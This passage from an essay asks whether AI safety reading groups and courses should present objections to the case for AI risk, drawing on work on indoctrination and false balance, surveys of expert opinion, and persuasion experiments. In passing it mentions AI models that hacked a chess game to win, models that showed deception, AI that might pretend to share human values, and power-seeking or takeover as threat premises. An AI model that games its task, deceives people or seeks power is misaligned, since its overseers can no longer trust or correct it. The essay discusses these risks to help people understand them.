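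| 2. It may have unintended goals and seek power | Developers train AI instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and training sometimes produces goals that nobody intended | Whether more capable systems will have goals that lead them to seek power |
| 3. It could disempower humanity | Many copies of one system can work at the same time | Whether they could overpower a whole society |
| 4. People may use it without adequate safeguards | Companies compete, and they already sell models that have shown some deception | Whether they would use a system that was clearly dangerous, and whether controls outside it would hold |
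| 5. You should consider working on the problem | Few people do so full-time (roughly 2,000 by BlueDot's count) | Whether more work would help, and whether you should be the one to do it |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept many of the claims in the middle column, which is some evidence that they don't just reflect the opinions of AI safety organisers. A course can easily establish these claims and then proceed as if it had also established those in the right-hand column. For example, the models that hacked a chess game to win show that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, but not that a more capable system would try to take power from people.

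Premise 5 differs from the others because much of it is about the participant. Whether Tom should leave his degree depends on his abilities, his finances and what he cares about, and he knows more about these than his facilitator does. Even if experts agreed completely on the first four premises, he couldn't decide what to do from those alone.

The rival criteria give less useful answers. Under the behavioural criterion, nearly everything in the middle column would be open too, because someone disputes it. The political criterion doesn't help with factual questions about how training works. Tillson describes another, which the education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy call "politically authentic" and apply to some political questions. Very roughly, it treats an issue as open if it is actively disputed in public politics. That could be useful for a session on whether governments should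 slow AI down, but politicians may be arguing about a question that researchers have settled, or ignoring one that researchers still dispute.

Hand's criterion also has a problem, because someone has to judge which views are reasonable, and an organiser who thinks all the objections are confused will classify everything as settled. Tillson's requirement of expert consensus helps, and surveys of researchers can roughly measure that consensus. An organiser can also ask whether people who accept the case for concern take an objection seriously. Grace and Garfinkel took several objections to premise 2 seriously, so it would be hard to argue that only ignorant people doubt it.

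### Whether a one-sided course indoctrinates people

Critics sometimes accuse AI safety groups of indoctrination, which is a stronger charge than failing to inform. *Moral education and indoctrination* (Hand, 2018) says that a teacher indoctrinates students, whatever her intention, if they end up holding beliefs on some basis other than evidence and argument. The philosopher John White instead defines indoctrination by the teacher's intention to prevent students from reflecting on a belief.

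Most one-sided courses don't fit White's definition, since their organisers ask people to discuss the readings and often invite criticism. Whether a course fits Hand's definition depends on why each participant believes the conclusion. Someone who followed the argument about power-seeking and found it convincing holds the belief rationally, even if reading Grace would have made her less convinced. She would not hold it rationally if she had accepted it because everyone she liked in the group had.

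Ranalli's *Indoctrination* (2022) lists leaving out widely accepted scientific facts among the things that lead people to accuse schools of indoctrination. A one-sided course does something close to this, but Grace's and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are arguments that informed people dispute, not widely accepted facts, so "indoctrination" seems too strong a word for most courses. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) takes the sensible middle position that teachers leading moral discussions in schools can pass on their own beliefs without indoctrinating anyone, but that the risk remains in many realistic situations.

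Hand thinks that beliefs which don't rest on evidence are hard to shift with evidence. A facilitator may therefore be able to tell whether participants' worries about AI rest on evidence by asking which discovery would make them less worried. Someone who can't name one may just be new to the subject, but it would be unwise to encourage that person to leave university.

### A former organiser's account

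The best-known complaint about how these beliefs form comes from Dave Banerjee, who resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group in 2023. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), he describes joining the group's introductory fellowship and loving it. Soon afterwards he spent several days among more experienced members. He knew little about the ideas they discussed and told himself not to change his mind too much. But almost everyone he spoke to thought AI safety was the most important problem, and he came home agreeing.

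Several months later, after rereading some criticisms of the movement, he decided that he had been "duped". He complained that he had adopted the belief for bad reasons and that people had rewarded him for it, though he didn't claim that anyone had lied to him or that AI safety was unimportant. Nobody in EA circles asked him why when he said he prioritised AI safety, but he had to justify himself when he later said that he might not.

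Banerjee also describes facilitating a fellowship and asking five participants in the last week which problem they considered most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety, although neither of the last two had a background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences and advanced programmes, and didn't follow up with the other three. He now thinks he should have helped the two who chose AI safety examine their reasons.

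Banerjee's summary of the eight-week programme is satirical. In the sixth week, participants are told that AI will kill everyone and that they should work on it. The seventh is the "What do you think?" week, in which the facilitator responds to anyone who criticises EA with a few minutes' lecture defending it. The eighth is about taking action. Banerjee admits that he is exaggerating and that some of the lectures were justified, but he thinks the description is close to the truth, especially when the facilitator is new and excited. If so, the session that should have helped participants form independent impressions taught them to expect resistance if they disagreed, just before the group asked them to act.

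He cautions that he probably overestimates how much facilitators influence people. Those who become highly involved may mostly be people whose views were already close to EA's. He also knew Columbia far better than anywhere else, and he was writing about an EA fellowship that spent about a week on AI, not a course devoted to AI safety.

Commenters found several weaknesses in his account. One thought that two people out of five was poor evidence of groupthink. This is clearly right, since the other three chose something else, and two people might have chosen AI safety even after a balanced course. The commenter suggested checking whether people could explain their beliefs in their own words or only repeated phrases they had heard, which would be much more informative than counting how many chose AI safety.

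Another commenter asked why anyone should need a background in AI to prioritise it, when nobody expects people who prioritise climate change to have studied climate science. If expertise were necessary, most people could have no priorities at all. Banerjee had said that newcomers need less evidence to choose a mainstream cause, but the commenter replied that this is just deference to wider society, which doesn't choose its causes very reliably. The commenter's argument succeeds against requiring expertise. However, a student who knows no climate science can rely on a strong scientific consensus that people are warming the planet, while a student who defers about premise 2 has to choose which experts to trust.

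Experiences also varied between groups. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of the problems, but had little opportunity to, because that group didn't run introductory fellowships. Someone who had attended Columbia-style fellowship seminars at Ivy League universities remembered fairly sophisticated evaluation of the arguments. But another student reported an experience almost identical to Banerjee's, and had left a group they had helped restart, because the others wouldn't engage with criticism of AI safety. People who recognise themselves in a post like Banerjee's are more likely to comment, so we can't tell from these replies which experience is typical.

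Two other comments are more directly about free choice. One commenter had asked several people working in AI-related EA jobs for the best arguments against longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a major priority. None could say much. The commenter noted that this might be innocent, since few of us could argue well against evolution. But longtermism is a disputed moral view, and people who have built a career on it should know why others reject it. The other commenter had met a new member of a university group who said they "should" believe that AI safety or longtermism came first. When asked what they actually prioritised, they said mental health. They had learned which answer the group wanted, and might have gone on to choose a career based on it.

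### Whether an advocacy group owes less

Many organisers would object that they are campaigners, not teachers. A student group that opposes factory farming doesn't have to hand out leaflets from the meat industry, and it doesn't wrong the people who join by leaving them out. AI safety groups are voluntary too, their members are adults, and newcomers can tell from the name what the group cares about. Some philosophers would agree that teachers are a special case. *Does indoctrination still matter*, by Hand, argues that indoctrination is a distinctive vice of teaching. In *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, Standley (2025) thinks it uncontroversial that educators should encourage students to revise their beliefs when the evidence demands it.

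This is a good defence of a stall at a freshers' fair, but a weaker one of an eight-week course, because participants come to rely on the people who run it. Surgical patients are in a similar position. According to LSU Law Center's *Alternative Treatments*, surgeons don't like to discuss treating patients without surgery. Patients may well know that surgeons favour operations, but a surgeon still has to mention the alternatives, because patients depend on her to tell them what the options are. Tom likewise depends on his facilitator if he asks her whether to leave his degree.

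A group that advertises a neutral course can't defend leaving out an objection by saying that it was only campaigning. One commenter on Banerjee's post took its main criticism to be that groups present EA as an open question, then steer people towards approved answers. The commenter was replying to someone who had argued that AI safety should dominate EA if it is where people can do the most good. Both could be right, since a group can devote itself to AI safety as long as it says so. But AI Safety USC's organisers say they want participants to form their own views, so they couldn't use the campaigning defence.

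BlueDot is somewhere in between. It is open about wanting to build a workforce, but it also calls AGI Strategy a course and promises that experts will help teach it. Most participants would reasonably expect to learn about the whole subject, including the reasons against joining that workforce. The new session on objections suggests that BlueDot accepts at least some responsibility for meeting that expectation.

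Organisers who would rather run a campaign could say on the application form that they think people should consider working on AI safety and that they chose the readings to argue for it. That would be enough for Ines, who only has to decide whether to spend another evening with the group, but not for Tom, because he would know that the reading list is selective but not what it leaves out. Before anyone in the group advises him to leave his degree, they should tell him the best reasons to stay or introduce him to someone who will.

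## Limited time and the danger of false balance

An organiser may agree that Tom should hear the best reasons to stay in chemistry and still leave them off the reading list. The course may have no room for them, or the organiser may think that giving critics equal space would mislead people about what experts believe. Organisers often treat these as one argument, but they need different answers. A longer course would solve the problem of time but not false balance, which even ten minutes of objections can create if the organiser handles them badly.

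### What objections cost in hours

Each of the five units in BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy takes five hours, so a whole unit on objections would use 20% of the course. One week on objections would use 12.5% of an eight-week course. The alternative in the last column is to set aside ten minutes of every discussion.

| Course | Total time | One whole unit | Ten minutes in every discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
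| AGI Strategy, five units | 25 hours, including reading | 5 hours (20%) | 50 minutes (3%) |
| Columbia's reading group, eight weeks | 16 hours | 2 hours (12.5%) | 80 minutes (8%) |
| Georgia Tech's fellowship, six weeks | 9 hours of discussion | 90 minutes (17%) | 60 minutes (11%) |

BlueDot would struggle to find a unit to cut. If it cut the material on what drives AI progress, participants would be worse at judging the objection that powerful AI is far off. If it cut the unit on contributing, it would lose much of its reason for running the course. A technical fellowship could make room more easily because it often spends several weeks on research methods, and someone who hasn't yet decided whether to believe the case for concern can probably skip one.

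Setting aside ten minutes a session for objections takes much less time but allows less discussion. If eight participants all speak, each gets 75 seconds. That is enough to ask whether Grace's comparison with faces weakens premise 2, if the group has just spent an hour on that premise. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about outside control needs more time because people have to read it before they can discuss it. The ten minutes belong in the middle of the meeting, since they would be lost at the end whenever the group ran late.

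A course can spend ten minutes on objections in each of four sessions and 50 minutes in a fifth, for a total of an hour and a half, or about 9% of a 16-hour course. BlueDot recently added a part on objections to Unit 4, which shows that even a short course can make room for them without giving up a unit.

These percentages overstate how much time objections take from the rest of the course, because participants also learn an argument by discussing objections to it. Answering the comparison with faces, for example, requires explaining why an AI system might pretend to share our values, which a course on AI risk needs to cover anyway. But the percentages leave out the time that a facilitator who has only recently taken the course will need to learn the objections and replies. Organisers could reduce that work by writing a page of notes once and sharing it, as they already do with reading lists.

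### Whether objections have to wait

Some organisers say that objections make no sense until people understand the case for concern, and this is often true. Grace's point about faces is baffling to anyone who hasn't heard that a small error in an AI system's values might be disastrous. A beginner who hears the objection before the argument may remember only that somebody thinks the argument is silly.

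But this is a reason to put an objection after the premise it disputes, not to leave the objection out. A course that covers premise 2 in week three can cover doubts about it that same week. Objections saved for the end may come too late for anyone who has already made career plans.

Some objections also require no earlier lessons. A newcomer can understand at the first meeting the argument that powerful AI might be a long way off, or that working on malaria might be a better use of her time. Harvard's students read "AI as Normal Technology" before their first class.

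If organisers save objections for an advanced course, most participants will hear the case for concern but leave before they reach the objections. Fewer than a fifth of Georgia Tech's fellows, for example, become engaged members of its group.

### What balance did to news about the climate

Giving opposing views equal time can mislead people even when there is plenty of time, and news about climate change is a well-known example. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 of the 3,543 articles about global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of these, 340 discussed whether people were contributing to the warming. About 53% of the 340 gave roughly equal attention to the views that people were contributing and that natural variation explained everything. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution. The rest split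 almost evenly between articles that emphasised doubts about the human contribution and articles that left those doubts out.

Boykoff and Boykoff thought that the 35% of articles that included the sceptics but made clear that most scientists disagreed with them came closest to the state of the science. An organiser who cites this research as a reason to leave critics out altogether is proposing something that the researchers didn't recommend and only 6% of the articles did.

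Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at 367 articles about what to do. In 78% of these, journalists balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or compulsory ones, which they counted as bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a real problem but criticises them for confusing what the science says with what people ought to do. This criticism seems right. A climate scientist can tell us how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but how much we should pay to avoid the warming also depends on what we value. Premise 5 likewise depends partly on our values.

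Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how balanced coverage affects readers, which counting articles can't show. In three experiments with about 800 people, he showed participants a table of how many critics had given a film good, mixed or bad reviews, and asked them to estimate its overall score. Some participants also saw a line from the best review and a line from the worst, and knew he had chosen them that way. They had the same table as everyone else, but distinguished less sharply between films that nearly all the critics liked and films that divided them. The effect ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, and was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which ensured they read it.

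Koehler then ran an experiment on economics, showing each of 393 participants the exact percentages of a panel of economists who agreed and disagreed with one of several statements. For example, 93% of the economists agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, while 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Adding one comment from each side made participants see much less agreement among the economists on lopsided questions like the carbon tax, but made little difference on divided ones like the minimum wage.

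This last result matters most for a reading group. Presenting two opposing experts distorts people's impressions when nearly all experts agree, but does little harm when experts are split. We therefore need to know what AI experts think to tell whether a session on objections would create a false balance.

Koehler's experiments have limits. He paid people 25 cents for a few minutes' work, and he measured what they thought the experts believed, not what they came to believe themselves. An hour's discussion might correct a wrong impression or make it worse. He suspected that a filmed debate would distort people's impressions of expert opinion more than a written comment does, which is a reason for caution about staging one.

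### Telling people how much support each side has

Journalists can counter false balance by presenting both sides and stating how much evidence or expert support each one has. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the mainstream view appeared alongside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But participants gave the contrarians less weight when they read a statement emphasising the consensus, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. Imundo and Rapp concluded that such statements could allow "fringe voices to be heard" without making a consensus look like a controversy.

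The remedy is probably incomplete, since the opposing comments still affected Koehler's participants even though they had precise figures in front of them. Presenting the figures differently may help, as Koehler cites a study of claims that vaccines cause autism in which figures worked better next to a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

Teachers, like journalists, can create false balance. According to the *Consensus Handbook* (2024), 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming, but the public thinks the figure is about 67%. Many science teachers don't know about the consensus either, and teach contrarian views alongside the mainstream science. An organiser who is similarly unaware of expert opinion on AI could make a similar mistake, by treating a fringe view as respectable or a common view as fringe.

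### What experts on AI believe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest detailed survey, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Katja Grace, who leads the survey for AI Impacts, also wrote the list of doubts about the case for concern described earlier. She ran another round in 2024, but its results were still to come when she wrote *FAQ* (Grace, 2025).

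One question in the 2023 survey asked for the probability that advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents got a version limited to the next hundred years, and all respondents also answered a more general question about extremely bad outcomes. Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

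Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Grace has a fairly good reply. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started reached the end, and people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. (By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned.)

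It is harder to know what people mean by 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey after headlines turned the figure into a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In a different survey from 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but about 750,000 times smaller when they were asked for odds of one in some number. Many people who say 5% may only mean that they can't rule something out. The first survey is good evidence that concern isn't limited to a few eccentrics, but much weaker evidence for any particular number.

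Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive also depend on the question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent forecasts, made in April and May 2026 by a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction).

| Survey | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
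| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
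| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |

The 69-year gap between the first two rows is strange, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know how to explain it. They also found that people expected machines to master every task in 17 years when asked to name a year, but in 34 when asked how likely it was by certain dates. The experts in the 2026 survey were uncertain too. They gave the milestone a 25% chance of happening by 2039, 75% by 2065, and 80% this century.

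The same panel compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it would matter as much as agriculture, and 11% that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, which puts their estimate of its importance close to the middle of expert opinion. A course would therefore be wrong to present them as lone contrarians, though the panel's answers don't show who is right about controlling AI.

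All these forecasts may be out of date. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026.

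Concern may have grown as well. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Sandle (2026) described a new survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. However, people can want a slowdown because of misuse or job losses, so we can't infer from that majority how many expect a takeover.

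### Whether AI risk is like climate change

None of these surveys found anything close to 97% agreement that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, or that it won't. In one forecasting tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Climate scientists long ago stopped disagreeing this much about whether people are warming the planet.

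It is also less clear who the experts are. Climate scientists study the subject they are asked about and can test their models against decades of measurements. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, AI researchers are experts in AI, not forecasting, and may know little about the institutions that will decide how people use it. Nobody has observed an AI takeover or a long period of living safely with systems much smarter than humans.

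The choice of experts can also decide the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. It roughly characterises them as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. An organiser who quoted only this group would be giving participants filtered evidence, just as a one-sided reading list would.

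So the argument from false balance mostly fails as a defence of one-sided courses. It applies when expert opinion is lopsided, and opinion about catastrophic risk isn't. If anything, a one-sided course risks suggesting a false consensus, because a participant who spends eight weeks reading worried experts will probably guess that most researchers consider a catastrophe likely. In 2023, the median researcher put the probability at 5% or 10%.

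Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers broadly agree with one part of the case for concern, that research on reducing the risks from AI should have a higher priority. A session that gave equal weight to the view that such research is a waste of effort would misrepresent their views, although a participant could still reasonably decide that somebody else should do the research.

### Why a rebuttal library is a doubtful model

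The person who interviewed 22 sceptics in the EA movement afterwards wanted to build a website like Skeptical Science, which collects myths about climate change and answers them at several levels of difficulty. The interviewer thought this format would make AI safety arguments easier for the public to find.

A commenter doubted that the model would transfer. Skeptical Science mostly corrects misinformation, the commenter said, and can do so because scientists essentially agree that people are causing climate change. The commenter asked whether there was an equally strong consensus about existential risk from AI. If not, it might be better to do more basic work first, such as finding out which arguments the disagreement depends on. Another person replied that there wasn't, and that AI risk wasn't yet a field of study in the way that climate science is. Technical AI researchers might be the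 best available experts, but they work on making local progress rather than predicting where it will lead. The first commenter concluded that a young field gains more from engaging with sceptics than from a campaign to educate them, which suits a mature field, and suggested having leading sceptics and proponents summarise their best arguments and debate them in plain language.

The commenter was right about the main point, but the two approaches can coexist. Some objections are simple mistakes, and a library of short answers to them would save facilitators a lot of time. But because this format is designed for correcting mistakes, it could make every objection look like a mistake.

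PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, a page of this kind, answers the objection that AGI is far away by saying that continued progress makes powerful AI "inevitable at some point", and that safety research needs plenty of time even if AGI is distant. The second point is a good argument for premise 5. But "inevitable" is stronger than the 80% chance this century that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave, and the page doesn't help someone like Tom, who needs to know whether he has time to finish his degree. Participants would learn more from reading an objection in the words of someone who holds it, with the reply next to it.

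### Giving objections the right weight

Organisers can reasonably leave out objections that events have made obsolete, as well as the claim that AGI is impossible, which is hard to reconcile with the forecasts above. If a participant raises one of these, the facilitator should still answer it, but it doesn't need an assigned reading.

Reading groups should include the objection that powerful AI is far off and give some indication of how many experts share it. BlueDot Impact's page for AGI Strategy quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027. A facilitator could add in one sentence that a panel of experts gave a median of 2050 for a similar milestone. Participants would then know that Amodei expects powerful AI much sooner than most experts do. They should also hear that AI has sometimes progressed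 faster than experts forecast, so that they don't assume powerful AI can't arrive before 2050. If a critic is certain that AGI is a century away, participants should likewise learn how that view compares with expert forecasts.

Grace's doubts about goals and Narayanan and Kapoor's case for outside control need serious discussion without being labelled as fringe views, because nothing in the surveys suggests that most experts reject either. When an objection concerns a participant's own career, the number of AI researchers who share it is nearly irrelevant.

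Including objections doesn't require giving them equal time. Boykoff and Boykoff point out that new and complicated ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, so equal time favours whichever side is easier to grasp. Explaining why an AI system might seek power takes an hour, while dismissing the idea as science fiction takes a few seconds. By the same reasoning, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument deserves more than ten minutes, since it is as unfamiliar to most newcomers as the case for concern. A course could spend nine-tenths of its time on the five premises and still be balanced, if the rest went to the objections most likely to change a well-informed person's mind.

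Skeptical Science's *Reasons to avoid false balance and fake debates* recommends telling people how much evidence or expert support each side has. In a reading group, participants who see a survey's median estimate first may adopt it instead of forming their own. They can avoid this by writing down their estimates before the facilitator shows them the survey results. In Koehler's economics experiment, people perceived about as much agreement among the experts whether they saw the figures for expert support before or after the opposing comments, so a group probably loses nothing by leaving the figures until the end of the discussion.

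## Whether hearing objections weakens motivation

Organisers who have time for objections and give each one the right weight may still worry that objections will dampen participants' enthusiasm. Few people work on AI safety full-time, and participants may be less inclined to join them after spending an hour on the weaknesses of one premise in the case for doing so.

### How objections could cost the field recruits

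The worry combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Objections make people think that a catastrophe is less likely.
- Objections make people less willing to act, even if they think a catastrophe is just as likely as before.
- Objections, or the debates they lead to, make people leave the course.

A lower estimate of the risk needn't change what someone does. If someone who gives each of premises 1 to 4 an 80% chance lowers premise 2 to 60% because of Grace's comparison with faces, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls from about 41% to about 31%. Few people would change careers over a 41% chance of catastrophe but ignore a 31% chance.

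People can also change their plans without changing their estimate. If Tom finishes his chemistry degree because he now thinks AGI is far off, an organiser who counts participants who find jobs this year would record a loss, although Tom may be more useful with the degree. Others may feel that they shouldn't bet a career on a question that experts can't settle.

The claim about leaving has some support from people who know student groups. A commenter on the proposal for truth-seeking teams warned that people can "get rapidly disenchanted by abstract philosophical discussion about cause prioritization", and that some come to treat effective altruism as "a purely intellectual exercise". This is plausible, but the commenter is describing a problem with abstraction rather than disagreement. The argument that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek power is as abstract as anything the critics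 have written, while Narayanan and Kapoor's story about the sepsis tool is concrete. Ignoring objections can also put people off, as happened to the fellow whose organisers thanked him for his criticism but carried on as before.

### What happens when persuaders mention the other side

Psychologists have studied a similar question since the Second World War. A two-sided message is a persuasive message that mentions opposing arguments. It is refutational if it also answers them.

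*The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints a 1949 study by Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield. In April 1945 the US Army was worried that its soldiers were too optimistic about how soon the war would end. Eight platoons heard a 15-minute radio programme arguing that it would take at least two years to defeat Japan after victory in Europe. Eight more heard a 19-minute version that made the same case but also covered American advantages, such as a stronger navy and Japan's shipping losses. Another eight heard neither. The researchers asked 625 soldiers before and after the programmes how long they expected the war to last.

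The table shows the net effect of each version. This is the percentage of soldiers who raised their estimate by at least six months minus the percentage who lowered it by at least that much, after subtracting the same difference for soldiers who heard no programme.

| Soldiers | One-sided version | Two-sided version |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a short war, had not finished high school | 44% | 51% |
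| Expected a short war, had finished high school | 30% | 44% |
| Expected a long war, had not finished high school | 64% | −3% |
| Expected a long war, had finished high school | 39% | 54% |

Over the whole sample, the two versions worked about equally well. The two-sided version did much worse only with less educated soldiers who already agreed with it, perhaps because it gave them doubts they hadn't had before. Organisers fear this effect, but most people on AI safety courses are students or graduates, and the two-sided version worked better on the more educated soldiers whether or not they had agreed beforehand. Only about a quarter of the soldiers had expected a long war, so the last two rows are based on few people.

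Both versions left out the possibility that the Soviet Union would join the war against Japan. Among optimistic soldiers who counted on a lot of Soviet help, 53% of those who heard the one-sided version said it did a good job of giving the facts, compared with only 37% of those who heard the two-sided version. Hovland and colleagues concluded that a message that seems to cover both sides can backfire if it omits an important argument the audience knows. People who would accept a one-sided message as one person's case expect a two-sided one to be complete. A course that advertises a session on "the objections" should therefore include those its participants already have.

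### Answered and unanswered objections

Later researchers separated messages that answer the opposing arguments from messages that only mention them. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) compared both kinds with one-sided messages, using 17 messages. Those that answered the opposing arguments persuaded people most, one-sided messages came next, and those that only mentioned the opposing arguments came last. An earlier meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, had found the same order, and so did another that Allen published in 1991.

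The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled a larger set of studies in 1999. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that messages that raised and refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages (an average correlation of 0.08 over 42 studies). Messages that mentioned opposing arguments without answering them were less persuasive than one-sided messages (a correlation of 0.05 over 65 studies).

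Both effects are small. If half of all listeners ended up agreeing, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54% agreed after a message that raised and answered objections, compared with 46% after a one-sided message. If the message left the objections unanswered, about 47.5% would agree, compared with 52.5% after a one-sided message. O'Keefe also found that the audience's education and initial opinion made little difference, so the differences the Army found between audiences may not apply elsewhere.

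O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed these 107 results from about 20,000 people. When they averaged both kinds of two-sided message together, the difference from one-sided messages was almost zero (−0.002). They also calculated that the result of the next similar study would probably fall between −0.277 and 0.273. In the earlier example, this means the two-sided message could win by 64% to 36% or lose by about as much. Across the 30 persuasion choices they examined, including this one, specifying the circumstances more precisely seldom made the results dependable. This research gives little support to organisers who are sure that objections will either weaken or strengthen conviction.

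Answered and unanswered objections have different effects because an unanswered objection gives the audience a reason to disagree, while answering it may remove a doubt listeners already had and also makes the speaker seem more trustworthy. O'Keefe found that, on topics other than advertising, messages that answered objections were seen as more credible than one-sided messages, while messages that left objections unanswered were not.

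The answer to an objection has to be good, though. According to *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, the more carefully people think about a message, the more the strength of its arguments matters, and reading groups are meant to make people think carefully. A facilitator who answers Narayanan and Kapoor with a remark about exponential growth may therefore weaken the case for concern more than the same remark would in a leaflet.

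Token inclusion does badly on this account because participants hear the objection but no reply. Honest inclusion sometimes looks similar. A facilitator who says that nobody knows what goals training will produce in more capable systems leaves an objection unanswered because it has no complete answer. The research suggests that this makes her slightly less persuasive on average. She should say it anyway, because participants would otherwise leave with more confidence than the evidence supports.

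### Inoculation against later arguments

Participants will also hear objections after the course ends. In 1953 Lumsdaine and Irving Janis played listeners either a one-sided or a two-sided programme, and later played some of them a programme arguing the opposite. The two versions were about equally persuasive at first. Among listeners who heard the opposing programme, the effect of the one-sided version almost vanished, while most of the effect of the two-sided version remained.

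According to the psychologist William McGuire's inoculation theory, a weakened objection can act like the weakened virus in a vaccine, prompting people to prepare a defence without changing their minds. McGuire (1961) compared answering objections to a belief with only giving arguments for it. He expected the supporting arguments to do little alone, because people ignore arguments for something that seems obvious. After hearing an objection, they would realise the belief was less secure than they had thought and pay more attention to the arguments for it.

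Even an organiser who only wants to recruit people has a reason to cover objections. Someone who finishes a one-sided course will sooner or later hear Narayanan on a podcast or talk to a sceptical supervisor. If the argument is new to them, they may wonder what else the course left out.

McGuire mostly studied beliefs that his participants had rarely heard anyone dispute, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Newcomers to AI safety have usually heard people laugh at the idea of an AI takeover, so his results may not apply to them in week one. The results may apply better to someone who has spent eight weeks in a group where everybody agrees.

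In another experiment on inoculation, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis found that answering some objections made people more resistant even to objections they hadn't yet heard. This is worrying because people who resist an argument before hearing it can't be judging whether it is any good, though organisers may be pleased if former participants aren't shaken by every new critic.

### What happened when people heard about AI risk

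*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed the argument with him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One objection was that models trained on human writing might be better able to understand human values.

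Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys before and after. In both, they estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

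So newcomers can hear objections and still become more worried. But because everyone at the event heard the objections, we can't tell whether people would have become even more worried without them. Soares was there to reply, so the evening was closer to a refutational message than to a debate that either side might win. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and the second survey came before people had time to reflect or look anything up.

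The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose more than anyone else's. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people felt they understood the subject better. They may be right, but an hour is a short time in which to become surer about a question on which researchers disagree so widely. If participants tell an organiser that the objections session made them more confident, that doesn't necessarily mean their judgement improved.

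In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tested whether readings change the minds of people who already know about AI. He surveyed 111 experts and randomly assigned each one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing misuse, didn't mention AGI or existential risk and served as a baseline. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

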